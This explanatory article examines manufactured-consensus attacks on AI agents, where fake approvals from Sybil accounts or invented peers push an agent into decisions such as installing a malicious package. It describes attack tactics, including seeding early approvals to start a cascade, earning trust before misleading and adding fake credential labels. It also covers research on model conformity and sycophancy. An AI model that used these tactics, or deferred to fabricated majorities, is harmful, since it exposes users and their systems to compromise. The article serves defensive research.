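# Manufactured-consensus attacks on AI agents

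## What the attack is and which agents it targets

A manufactured-consensus attack is an attempt to steer an AI agent by making many voices appear to agree. An agent here is a language model that acts through tools or messages to carry out a task. Agents often read the conclusions of other agents or web page authors before making a choice, and the attack exploits this. The attacker controls how many parties seem to hold a view and how independent of one another they seem, without giving the agent orders or needing a good argument.

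*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a loop in which the model plans a step, the software around it carries the step out, and the result returns to the model as new input. Anything another agent writes can reach the model through the same loop. The report uses "link" for any channel through which one agent affects another, such as a direct message or a file that both can read and write.

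Builders create such links so that one agent can split a large job among several workers, and so that agents can avoid repeating what others have already tried. Agents can also catch each other's mistakes, provided they don't all make the same ones. Catching mistakes is the main reason to use a panel, a fixed group of agents that debate, vote or advise. Often one agent, called the deciding agent, reads the others' views and makes the final choice. The attack targets this agent. The others are its peers, a term that also covers participants that only look like other agents.

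Most of the exposure today probably lies outside formal panels. From talks with a selection of firms, Reid and colleagues concluded that in mid-2026 companies rarely connected agents to one another by design. The main exception was coding tools that launch worker agents for sub-tasks. Otherwise, agents encountered each other through shared documents, calendars and codebases. The more common target is therefore likely an agent that reads a thread, a file or a set of search results in which several authors seem to agree. Who controls the place where the agent reads also matters, because inside one company an attacker must first take over an agent or an account, while on an open board the attacker may only need to post.

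### Five approvals for one package

Suppose a coding agent needs to read an unusual file format and finds a package, a bundle of ready-made code, that seems to do the job. Before installing it, the agent has to decide whether it is safe, because the package would run a stranger's code with the agent's own permissions, which may include access to passwords and the company's source code. The agent checks a shared board where agents leave notes about packages they have used. It finds five posts under five names, each reporting that the package installed cleanly and is safe, so it installs the package.

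One party wrote all five posts. Nobody tested anything.

Each post is unremarkable on its own. After reading just one, the agent might have inspected the code or asked its user, but after five, more checking can look like wasted effort. A board with five honest reports from five real tests could look exactly the same. The two boards differ in the origins of their reports, meaning the observation, test or document from which each report ultimately derives. Five testers working separately supply five origins, while the attacker supplies at most one, which here is a bare assertion. Only the honest board has source independence, meaning that the errors in its reports do not come from a common origin, author or controller. A fabricated majority is apparent agreement among voices that an attacker controls or has invented.

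### What the attack is not

Prompt injection is the best-known way to attack an agent through the material it reads. The attacker hides an instruction in a web page or message, and the agent follows it as though it came from the user. On the package board, a post would contain a hidden command to install the package. One such post can be enough, but a filter that searches for commands could catch it. The same filter would miss five bland approvals because they contain no command.

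Persuasion by one strong argument also differs from manufactured consensus. A single poster might publish a detailed security audit, honest or forged, that explains why the package is safe. The agent can examine the audit's reasoning, and posting the same audit under four more names would not make that reasoning stronger.

A fairly clean way to separate the effect of a fabricated majority from the effect of what the posts say is to keep their wording fixed and change only the number of apparent authors. If the agent's decision changes with that number, the apparent majority is influencing it. Researchers measure this as conformity, a shift from the answer a model gives alone toward the answer its peers give. Real attackers have no reason to keep the two effects separate. *GroupGuard* (2026) includes an attack called "False Consensus" in which accomplices endorse one another and add new reasons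 as they go, so that their coordination looks like independent agreement. When an attack combines reasons and numbers in this way, its success alone doesn't show which of them swayed the target.

Honest herding is the hardest case to distinguish from the attack. Suppose one agent tests the package, misses the malicious part and posts an approval. Four later agents read that post, treat the question as settled and add their own approvals. Nobody has lied, yet the board again shows five approvals with one origin. Together they are worth about as much as the first agent's test, which is more than the attacker's board is worth but far less than it appears. The distinction matters mostly for defence. Checking whether the five accounts belong to five parties would expose the attacker but not the herding, while tracing each approval back to a test would reveal the problem in both cases. An attacker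 can also use herding by planting one or two early approvals and letting honest agents supply the rest. This still counts as the attack because somebody set out to create the appearance of independent agreement, even though most of the approvals are honest.

An attacker can reach the deciding agent in several ways. The simplest is to invent peers in the prompt. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) listed the answers of up to ten nonexistent participants and found that all six models tested conformed to some degree. Outside a laboratory, the attacker needs control over some text that reaches the prompt, such as a forged summary of a discussion. An attacker can also compromise members of a real panel. *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (2026) and *Persuasion from Within* (2026) each put one malicious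 agent into a group that is trying to gather at a single position on a line. That agent tries to prevent agreement, so these papers show how an attacker can act from inside a group, but not how it can create a false majority. Where joining is easy, the attacker can run Sybil identities, which pose as separate parties but belong to one, as happens on the package board. The attacker can also copy one claim across many web pages, so that a search returns what looks like broad agreement.

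### Why a group's answer carries weight

The classic evidence that a false majority can sway people's judgement is Asch (1955), *Opinions and Social Pressure*. Asch placed one student in a group of apparent fellow subjects who were following his instructions. Each person said aloud which of three lines matched a standard line, a task on which people make mistakes less than 1% of the time without pressure. On 12 of the 18 trials, the rest of the group unanimously named a wrong line, and the 123 real subjects went along in 36.8% of their answers on those trials. Other accounts often give about 32%, as FORRT's *Conformity* does. Asch's own rate against exactly three opponents was 31.8%.

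The effect has held up reasonably well. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) recruited 210 people in Bern, used five confederates per group and found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when correct answers earned money. They also cite a meta-analysis of 44 strict replications that found an average error rate of 25%. But most of the answers in Asch's experiment were correct, and about a quarter of his subjects never followed the majority.

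Asch also varied the make-up of the majority, and those results are more relevant to an attacker's choices. One opponent produced errors on 3.6% of trials, two on 13.6% and three on 31.8%. Adding more opponents after that made little difference, and fifteen did no better than three. A single ally who answered correctly cut the subjects' errors to a quarter of what a unanimous majority produced. Errors dropped to 9% even when the dissenter was more wrong than the majority. For people, unanimity seems to matter more than numbers once there are three or so voices. If agents behaved the same way, one sceptical post on the package board would weaken the attack more than a sixth approval would strengthen it.

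In the interviews, many of the subjects who yielded said they had suspected that the others were "sheep" following whoever spoke first. They yielded even though they had noticed that the others' answers might not be independent.

Asch's design could not show why people went along. Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, distinguished two reasons. Normative influence is pressure to meet others' expectations, as when the student names the wrong line to avoid ridicule or out of a sense of obligation. They defined informational influence as an influence "to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality", as when the student takes three people's reports as a sign that his own eyes may be wrong. The two usually occur together, but either can occur alone.

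To separate them, Deutsch and Gerard ran one version of the experiment with partitions between the students. Each student answered by pressing a button and saw what appeared to be the answers of three peers as lights on a panel. The lights weren't connected to the buttons, and a hidden accomplice controlled them all with master switches. The set-up is an early close parallel to the package board, because one party supplied three apparent opinions and the student faced no one they might want to please.

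| Condition | Average errors towards the false majority, out of 24 trials |
|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.08 |
| Partitions and lights | 5.92 |
| Partitions and lights, with a prize for the most accurate groups | 12.47 |
| Partitions and lights, own answer on paper first | 1.37 |

Seating students behind partitions, where they answered anonymously, lowered the errors only modestly. The group still had considerable influence, since Asch's control subjects, who judged alone, averaged well under one error each. Deutsch and Gerard attributed the remaining influence at least partly to information, but not entirely, because questionnaires showed that many of the students had not realised they were anonymous. Offering a pair of theatre tickets to each member of a winning group more than doubled the errors. That increase is hard to explain except as normative influence, since the lights showing the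 others' answers carried the same information as before. Writing an answer down first removed most of the group's effect. Students were also more easily swayed when they judged the lines from memory, which fits the idea that people rely more on the group's answer when they are less certain.

Informational influence does not require social feeling. Deutsch and Gerard pointed out that a reading from a trusted measuring instrument could change a person's judgement by essentially the same process. Of the two kinds of influence, this one is easier to apply to software. An agent that reads five approvals and leans towards installing is treating them like readings from five instruments, which would be sensible if the approvals were independent. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou use both labels for their tests on models, but caution that they do not claim a model experiences social pressure.

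### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the closest thing in language models to normative influence. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) define it in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* as the tendency to affirm a user's stated or implied view even when that conflicts with the facts or sound judgement. Training is part of the cause. Human raters compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and further training shifts the assistant towards answers that score well. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model learns to score agreement highly.

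In the idealised version that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training turns the original model $\pi_{\text{base}}$ into

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a possible response, $r$ the learned reward and $\beta$ the strength of the training pressure. Every response keeps its original probability times a factor that grows with its reward. When the user holds a false belief and the pressure is weak, sycophancy rises if responses that endorse the belief earn a higher average reward than responses that correct it. The size of the rise also depends on $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that the original model endorses the belief. A model that almost never did so leaves training little to amplify. The problem has reached deployed products: as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts,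 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 after it became excessively flattering.

Training for approval can't be the only cause, though. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) followed five families of open models from the base model, which has only learned to continue text, through the later training stages. It separately measured two behaviours that other studies tend to combine. The first was deferring to a claim already in the prompt. Every base model did this, and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable speaker, before any training on human preferences. The second was giving up an answer after the user objects. Base models largely kept their answers, while every later version gave them up more often.

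The approvals on the package board resemble the claim in the prompt, since the agent reads them before it answers. That suggests a developer could stop the reward from favoring agreement and still leave the agent open to a fabricated majority. A panel debate, in which peers dispute an answer the agent has already given, seems more like the user's objection, and there the later training may account for more of the agent's vulnerability. Both inferences are tentative because Yao and colleagues tested models of seven or eight billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, with one speaker at a time and no crowd.

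## How much agreement should count as evidence

Five independent approvals deserve much more trust than one. The classic argument is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its modern form. Every member of a group answers a yes-or-no question, each is right with the same probability $p$ above one half, and whether one member is right has no bearing on whether the others are. The chance that the majority is right then rises with the size of the group (counting odd sizes only, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty:

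$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k>n/2}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

If testers are right 70% of the time, the majority is right 83.7% of the time in a group of five and 92.2% in a group of eleven.

The theorem describes a panel before anyone has seen its votes. An agent that has already read the board needs Bayes' rule instead. Suppose each tester approves a safe package 70% of the time and a malicious one 30% of the time. Each independent approval then multiplies the odds that the package is safe by 0.7/0.3, and in general

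$$\text{odds after } n \text{ approvals} = \text{prior odds} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{n}$$

If advisers are independent and each is right 70% of the time, five approvals turn even odds into about 69 to 1, or 98.6%. Each approval multiplies the odds by the same factor that a rejection divides them by, so only the margin matters. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives an example with fourteen such advisers. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time after an 8–6 split, the same as after two approvals and no rejections.

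Agreement is stronger evidence when there are many possible answers, because independent mistakes are less likely to match. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) makes this point about open-ended reasoning, where the correct answer can win a vote even if most solvers miss it. If each solver is right 40% of the time and the mistakes spread evenly over ten wrong answers, two solvers who independently give the same answer are right about 82% of the time.

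### What a copy adds

Five copies of one approval leave the package at 70%, exactly where the first approval put it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, worked out why while asking how a novice should choose between disagreeing experts. Let $H$ be the claim that the package is safe, $X$ the first approval and $Y$ the second. The weight of both together is

$$\frac{P(X,Y\mid H)}{P(X,Y\mid \neg H)} = \frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid \neg H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X,H)}{P(Y\mid X,\neg H)}$$

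If the second poster repeats whatever the first one posts, both terms of the last fraction equal 1, so the second approval adds no evidence. Goldman's example is a guru with slavish followers. A follower who repeats the guru only 80% of the time, or 40%, also adds no evidence if that rate is the same whether the guru is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a follower a "non-discriminating reflector".

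A second report adds evidence only if its author had some chance of catching a mistake in the first. The author could run a separate test, or read the first tester's reasons and look seriously for a flaw. Two reports can therefore be partly independent even when one author has read the other.

Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, agrees that going by the numbers is often a bad idea, but objects that Goldman relies on a principle about non-independent opinions that is not true in general. The principle can fail when a follower knows whom to copy. Suppose half of all testers are right 90% of the time and the other half guess, so that a tester picked at random is right 70% of the time. A follower runs no tests but knows who the good testers are and copies only them. An approval from an unknown tester is 70% likely to be right, but if the follower repeats it, the probability rises to 90%.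 Goldman's formula handles this case correctly, because such a follower is more likely to repeat a true approval than a false one. The mistake is to assume that a follower who ran no test adds no evidence. A second follower with the same knowledge, however, would add none.

Barnett (2019), in *Belief Dependence*, proposes a criterion that fits both kinds of follower. If we could have predicted with certainty that two people, or twenty, would agree, their shared belief counts as no more evidence than one of their beliefs alone. By this criterion, agreement among the guru's followers adds no evidence beyond one follower's belief, and the same is true of five posts by one attacker.

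An agent may know nothing about how the posters are related. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice may presume independence until there is evidence against it. Goldman thought this a poor default because people who work in the same field so often draw on the same third party. It looks worse on a board where anyone can open five accounts. Goldman did allow that following the majority might be right when all or almost all of the other experts take one side, but an attacker would also choose to fake near-unanimity. Later tests examine whether language models discount copies at all.

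### How careful agents end up copying

Herding can happen even when every agent is honest and reasons correctly. Banerjee (1992) and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed this in models where people choose one after another and see earlier choices but not the private evidence behind them. Bikhchandani et al. called the result an informational cascade.

Suppose each agent on the package board runs its own test, reads the earlier verdicts and posts the more probable verdict. If the evidence is balanced, it posts its own result. The first agent posts its result. The second does too, because even a result that contradicts the first verdict only leaves the evidence balanced. If both approve, the third agent will approve regardless of its own result, because two approvals outweigh one failure. Later agents therefore can't infer its result from its post, so the fourth agent is in the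 same position as the third, as is every agent after it.

A hundred approvals on the board then provide only as much evidence as two tests, which supports 84.5% confidence that the package is safe. If the package is malicious, the process ends in a run of approvals about 15.5% of the time, however many agents join. If eleven agents each posted their own test results instead, the majority would be wrong only 7.8% of the time, and a larger group would be wrong less often.

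Two planted approvals are enough to start such a run, because an honest agent whose own test then fails still sees a 70% chance that the package is safe and adds a third approval. But the run is also easy to stop, because it rests on so little evidence. If that agent had posted its failed test instead of its conclusion, one more failed test would have brought the odds back to even.

### Honest reports that fail together

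Testers who never communicate can still make the same mistake. Suppose malicious code lies dormant for a week, and every tester runs the package for an hour and approves it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces such correlations to common causes, such as shared evidence or a shared method, and notes a problem this creates for Condorcet's jury theorem. One can restore the independence the theorem requires by looking only at cases where the common causes are the same. But in some of those cases, like the dormant code, the evidence is misleading, so most testers are wrong and a larger panel is even more likely to be wrong.

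A standard way to discount for shared error is to ask how many independent reports would be as informative as $n$ correlated ones. If every report has accuracy $p$ and every pair has correlation $r$, the share of correct reports has variance $\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\left[1+(n-1)r\right]$, as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) sets out. Matching this to the variance of independent reports gives the effective number:

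$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Ten reports at $r=0.5$ count as about 1.8 independent reports, and adding more at that correlation can't raise the total above $1/r = 2$. The formula assumes that all reports are equally accurate and that every pair is equally correlated. It also describes how much the average of the reports varies, so using 1.8 as the number of approvals in the odds formula gives at best a rough guide.

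Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard and 349 on another. Among the 71, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Among the 349, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed, so picking the best model from each company doesn't solve the problem. In the earlier example with ten possible wrong answers, two matching answers were right 82% of the time. If two solvers who are both wrong give the same answer 60% of the time, that falls to about 43%, hardly better than one solver alone.

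Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated the effective number of independent votes for a panel of nine models from seven families. The models judged 1,000 sentence pairs, deciding whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine worth 2.18 independent votes. The panel got 72.0% of the pairs right, and its best member got 71.8%. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time, compared with a predicted rate of over 99.9% for independent judges.

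Ambiguous pairs, where an "error" may be only a minority reading, can't explain most of the result. On pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their errors more correlated. The panel includes models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models could differ, but the link that Kim and colleagues found between accuracy and shared error gives little reason to expect more independence.

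Work on other tasks points the same way:

- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.
- In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge panels beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points.
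- In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), models estimated quantities, and the average errors of two different models on the same question correlated at roughly 0.6 to 0.7 on the robust measures.

The estimation study also measured the error when one model answers the same question several times. The random part of the error was practically uncorrelated between answers, but every answer had the same bias on that question, which averaging can't remove.

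Honest agreement still has some value as evidence. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) call agreement "graded evidence, not certification." They studied repeated samples from single models and found that correct answers tended to have more agreement, but not reliably. A randomly chosen correct consensus showed more agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one between 61% and 85% of the time.

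### When the whole panel may be fake

The examples so far assume that someone tested something. If there is also a 10% chance that one party invented the whole panel, in which case every post approves the package whatever it contains, a safe package collects five approvals out of five with probability $0.9 \times 0.7^5 + 0.1 \approx 0.251$, and a malicious one with probability $0.9 \times 0.3^5 + 0.1 \approx 0.102$. The first figure is about 2.5 times the second, so five approvals raise the probability that the package is safe from 50% to only 71%. Twenty approvals leave it at about 50%, the same as before the agent read any posts.

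| Approvals, all in agreement | Panel certainly honest and independent | 1% chance of a fabricated panel | 10% chance of a fabricated panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 66.4% |
| 3 | 92.7% | 90.5% | 76.7% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 93.4% | 71.1% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 79.1% | 55.6% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 51.9% | 50.2% |

*Probability that the package is safe, from even prior odds, with testers who are right 70% of the time.*

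Confidence rises and then falls as unanimous approvals accumulate, because honest testers with a 30% error rate rarely all agree. Even on a safe package, five of them would all approve only 17% of the time, and twenty would do so less than once in a thousand. A fabricated panel always approves unanimously, so the longer the run of approvals, the more likely the panel is fake.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found this pattern in settings with no attacker. For witnesses identifying a suspect in a police line-up, they combined error rates from eyewitness experiments with a small chance that the line-up is biased, in which case 90% of witnesses choose the suspect whether or not he is guilty. With a 1% chance of bias, no number of unanimous witnesses could raise the probability of guilt to 95%. With a 0.01% chance, the probability of guilt peaked at five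 witnesses, and ten were weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues compare this with a Talmudic rule that the Sanhedrin, which tried most capital cases with 23 judges, must acquit a defendant whom the judges unanimously find guilty.

A general limit follows from the same arithmetic. Let $s$ be the chance that the panel is fabricated, and let $a$ and $b$ be the chances that an honest panel would approve unanimously if the package were safe or malicious. Unanimous approval multiplies the odds by

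$$\frac{(1-s)\,a+s}{(1-s)\,b+s}\;\le\;\frac{1}{s}$$

The numerator is a probability, so it can't exceed 1, and the denominator can't fall below $s$. The fraction therefore can't exceed $1/s$, however large the panel or accurate the testers. With a 10% chance of fabrication, agreement can multiply the odds by at most 10, which raises even odds to 91%. Reaching 99% from even odds through agreement alone requires a chance of fabrication of about 1% or less.

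The effective number misses this danger almost completely. With a 10% chance of fabrication, any two approvals of a malicious package have a correlation of only about 0.19, because the panel is honest in most cases. The formula therefore counts twenty approvals as more than four independent ones, which would put the package at about 98%, when the true figure is 50%. The correlation is an average over all cases, but the approvals all fail together in the fabricated ones. A model of honest error can instead let the correlation differ between good and bad cases, as *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) does.

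Honest AI agents are often unanimous, so unanimity alone is not suspicious. The fall in the table depends on honest testers disagreeing often, as independent ones do. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that even among twenty independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, at least two will dissent from the rest in about 61% of cases. Real models disagree much less than independent advisers would. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges with the same average accuracy would have been unanimous on roughly 3% of them. An agent that treated every unanimous panel as a fraud would raise many false alarms. The $1/s$ limit is safer because it doesn't depend on how honest panels behave.

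The calculation also favors the attacker by assuming that fabrication is equally likely for safe and malicious packages, even though an attacker has more reason to invent support for a malicious one. If fabricated panels appear for 10% of malicious packages and no safe ones, the package has a 62% chance of being safe after five approvals and less than a 1% chance after twenty. The limit on how strong the evidence can be depends only on the chance of fabrication when the package is malicious. Inside a company where every account belongs to a known agent, that chance may be small enough for agreement to be strong evidence. On an open board, it could be close to 1 for any package that someone badly wants installed, and then even a very long list of approvals is almost no evidence that the package is safe.

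## How far agents follow a reported majority, and what changes it

An agent may act on a long list of approvals even when the list provides almost no evidence. In recent experiments, the effect of a reported majority ranged from none to near-total conformity, depending on the question, the peers and the instructions.

### The size of the crowd

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou ran the most recent of these experiments, in October 2026, on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their invented participants vote on the best word to fill a blank in a sentence, a task close to the word prediction that language models are trained on. The researchers first asked each model 100 times for a word to complete each of ten sentences. GPT-6 Luna's most frequent word was "relentless" in a sentence about the destruction of a rainforest going ahead despite protests. The researchers counted any word that a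 model gave at least five times as one of its preferred words. A separate model then supplied words that the tested model had never given, at three distances in meaning from its most frequent word (near, medium and far).

The test was multiple choice, with two of these words and two poorly fitting fillers as options. The model first answered 100 times alone. It then answered 100 times after reading that one other participant had chosen whichever of the two words the model had picked less often, and another 100 times each for groups of 2, 5 and 10 who had all chosen that word. The conformity shift is the change in how often the model picked the group's word.

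| Pair of words on offer | Mean shift towards the group's word, ten participants |
|---|---|
| Favourite and another preferred word | 49 points |
| Favourite and a near word the model never gave | 30 points |
| Favourite and a medium word it never gave | 24 points |
| Favourite and a far word it never gave | 0 points |
| Near and medium words, neither of which it gave | 43 points |

When models chose which of two words they preferred, a single participant moved them by 22 points. This could be reasonable, since Bayes' rule gives a shift of 20 points for a model that is evenly split and takes the participant to be right 70% of the time. Going from five participants to ten changed the average by less than 3 points for every type of question. Similarly, fifteen opponents had no more effect than three in Asch's experiment. Some models, including GPT-6 Sol, even followed ten participants less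 than they followed five. They may have been slightly suspicious of perfect agreement, but the experiment doesn't test for that.

The shift varied by model. With ten participants and two preferred words, it was 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also varied by question, which the averages obscure. Only 38 of the 60 questions with a near word, and 28 of the 60 with a medium one, showed a statistically significant rise at any group size.

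The largest shifts in the table are the least worrying, because moving from one good word to another does no harm. The crowd mostly swayed models between answers they already found acceptable, and it never got a model to accept a clearly bad one. The last row suggests why, since the crowd swayed the model much more easily when the model's favourite answer was not among the options. On the package board, this would make it easier to sway a choice between two similar-looking packages than a choice between a sound package and an obviously broken one. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that an attacker could lead a model a long way through small, plausible steps, each backed by a few voices. That seems right to worry about, but they did not test such a sequence.

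Every participant in that experiment agreed, whereas *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) mixed honest and dishonest peers. The deciding agent read an answer and a short reason from each of five peers. Between zero and five of them were adversaries, told to argue persuasively for one particular wrong option and to make up support if necessary. The questions came from three existing tests: MMLU-Pro, which has hard exam questions with ten options each; BBQ, which checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes; and MetaTool, which asks whether a task needs an outside tool and which one. In half of the BBQ questions, the text doesn't give enough information to decide, and the right answer is that it can't be determined.

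| Deciding agent and questions | 0 adversaries | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, social science exam questions | 75.0% | 73.5% | 66.0% | 54.5% | 41.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B, social science exam questions | 61.5% | 57.0% | 36.0% | 17.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o, BBQ questions on gender, text unclear | 97.4% | 96.3% | 82.7% | 38.3% | 16.7% |
| o4-mini, BBQ questions on race, text unclear | 99.0% | 98.6% | 66.8% | 54.7% | 27.8% |

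*Accuracy of the deciding agent, from the results of Ko and colleagues.*

Ko and colleagues describe a collapse once three of the five peers are adversaries. Most of the models were indeed little affected by one or two adversaries and did worse with three. But on the BBQ questions with unclear text, most of them had their largest drop when the fourth or fifth adversary was added. Because each new adversary replaced an honest peer, the design can't show whether the extra wrong answers or the missing right ones matter more.

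An attacker can also have the crowd earn the agent's trust before misleading it. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) tested this on models that are now old, using BenchForm, a benchmark of 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. When six peers all gave the same wrong answer before the model answered, the largest model in each of five series got wrong an average of 23.5% of the questions it had answered correctly alone, from 10.0% for Llama 3.1 405B to 39.7% for Gemma 2 27B. When the peers had been right in earlier rounds and then all gave the same wrong answer, the average rose to 31.3%, although Gemma 2's rate fell. Llama 3 70B's rate rose from 33.9% after one round of correct answers to 44.4% after five. An attacker might therefore do better by posting honest reviews for a while before posting false ones.

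BenchForm's highest average, 47.2%, comes from a condition in which peers with a record of wrong answers then gave the right one, and the model rejected it. Weng and colleagues count this as conformity, but it measures misplaced distrust of the peers' current answer.

### The model's own uncertainty

A model's confidence when it answers a question alone gives a fair idea of whether it will keep its answer when peers disagree. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Conformity in Large Language Models* for four families of small open models, with seven to nine billion parameters. For factual questions, they kept only those that a model answered correctly alone, then placed it in a dialogue after up to nine participants who all gave the same wrong answer. Models had initially assigned a higher probability to their own answers on questions where they never gave way than on questions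 where they gave way at least once.

Llama 3 8B also conformed more in subjects where it was less accurate. Across the 57 subjects of MMLU, the older and easier version of MMLU-Pro, its accuracy and conformity had a correlation of −0.78. Zhu and colleagues also ran a control in which the participants gave wrong answers picked at random. Adding more of these participants barely affected accuracy, so the damage came from the participants' agreement rather than their number.

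A much larger comparison, *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), followed in September 2026. It tested twelve open models, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, on nine tasks that ranged from a text version of Asch's lines to exam questions and logic puzzles. Each model saw seven peers give the same wrong letter, with no reasons, and had to reply with only a letter. The results include only questions that the model had answered correctly on its own. On average, the models adopted the peers' answer 13.3% of the time, well below the rate for Asch's subjects. Llama 3.2 3B raised that average by conforming 40.8% of the time. No other model exceeded 16.9%, and the other eleven averaged about 10.8%.

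Here too, each model tended to conform most on the tasks that the other models found hardest. Size seems to help mainly by making more questions easy. Larger models solved far more questions alone, but when models had to answer without reasoning, size by itself did not significantly predict how often they conformed. Soffer and colleagues cite a similar result from *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026), which studied models that also take images. The larger models conformed less on simple tasks but were as vulnerable as small ones on tasks near the limit of their ability.

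Having the answer in the text can help a model resist adversaries, but it doesn't make the model safe. On BBQ questions about race, o4-mini scored 71.7% against five adversaries when the text contained the answer and 27.8% when the text was unclear. Qwen2.5 14B showed the reverse against three adversaries, scoring 40.2% on gender questions whose text gave the answer and 93.7% on unclear ones. This is possibly because the model tends to say that the information is insufficient, which is correct when the text is unclear but helps an adversary who argues for caution when the text gives the answer.

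In all four model families that Zhu and colleagues tested, the version trained to follow instructions conformed less than the base model. This fits Yao and colleagues' finding that base models already defer to claims in the prompt.

### Group labels and credentials

An attacker who invents peers can also make up their identities. Soffer and colleagues gave each peer a group label and added one sentence to the prompt to assign the deciding agent to a group. One version used the meaningless group names Blue and Green. The other two used real differences, one between AI and human and the other between same and different model families.

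| Labels | Wrong majority from the agent's own group | Wrong majority from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Blue and Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Same and different model family | 16.4% | 6.9% |

*Share of trials in which the agent adopted the peers' wrong answer, averaged over twelve models. Without labels there is only one condition.*

Agents conform modestly more to a majority from their own group, and the increase isn't statistically significant when the groups are model families. In the human experiment that inspired the design, as Soffer and colleagues report it, conformity rose from 32% to 58% when the majority came from a person's own group and fell to 8% when it came from the other group. In models, the drop for outsiders is the stronger effect. It is also the odder one, because it was largest when the groups were defined by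 a colour. A human majority caused almost no drop. Soffer and colleagues suggest that either training teaches models to take human input seriously or models already assume unlabelled participants are human, but their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Claimed credentials had a larger effect than group names. When the prompt described the wrong majority as safety-aligned or safety-audited systems, conformity rose from 13.3% to 23.5%. When the prompt left out the agent's own standing, conformity was 19.6% with a majority described as having the credential and 6.2% with one described as lacking it. Nothing backed up these descriptions, so an attacker whose text can reach the prompt could presumably write them as easily as an honest peer could. On the package board, putting "audited" in a poster's name may help the attacker more than a sixth approval would.

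### A correct ally

Asch's subjects conformed much less when one other person answered correctly. Soffer and colleagues tested whether the same holds for models by having some of the seven peers answer correctly, without any group labels. With one correct peer, average conformity went from 13.3% to 14.1%, which is not a statistically significant change.

| Correct allies among seven peers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
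|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two small models (up to 4 billion parameters) | 27.8% | 29.2% | 25.2% | 15.2% | 3.5% |
| Six medium models (7 to 14 billion) | 10.4% | 13.5% | 11.5% | 6.0% | 2.9% |
| Four large models (27 billion and more) | 7.1% | 6.0% | 4.3% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

The smaller models roughly follow the head count. They give up the wrong answer when it is about to lose its majority, and a single dissenter either doesn't help them or makes them do slightly worse. The first dissenter does help the larger models, but only by about a point, and those models needed help least. Protecting a small model in this setting would take almost as many honest voices as the attacker has false ones.

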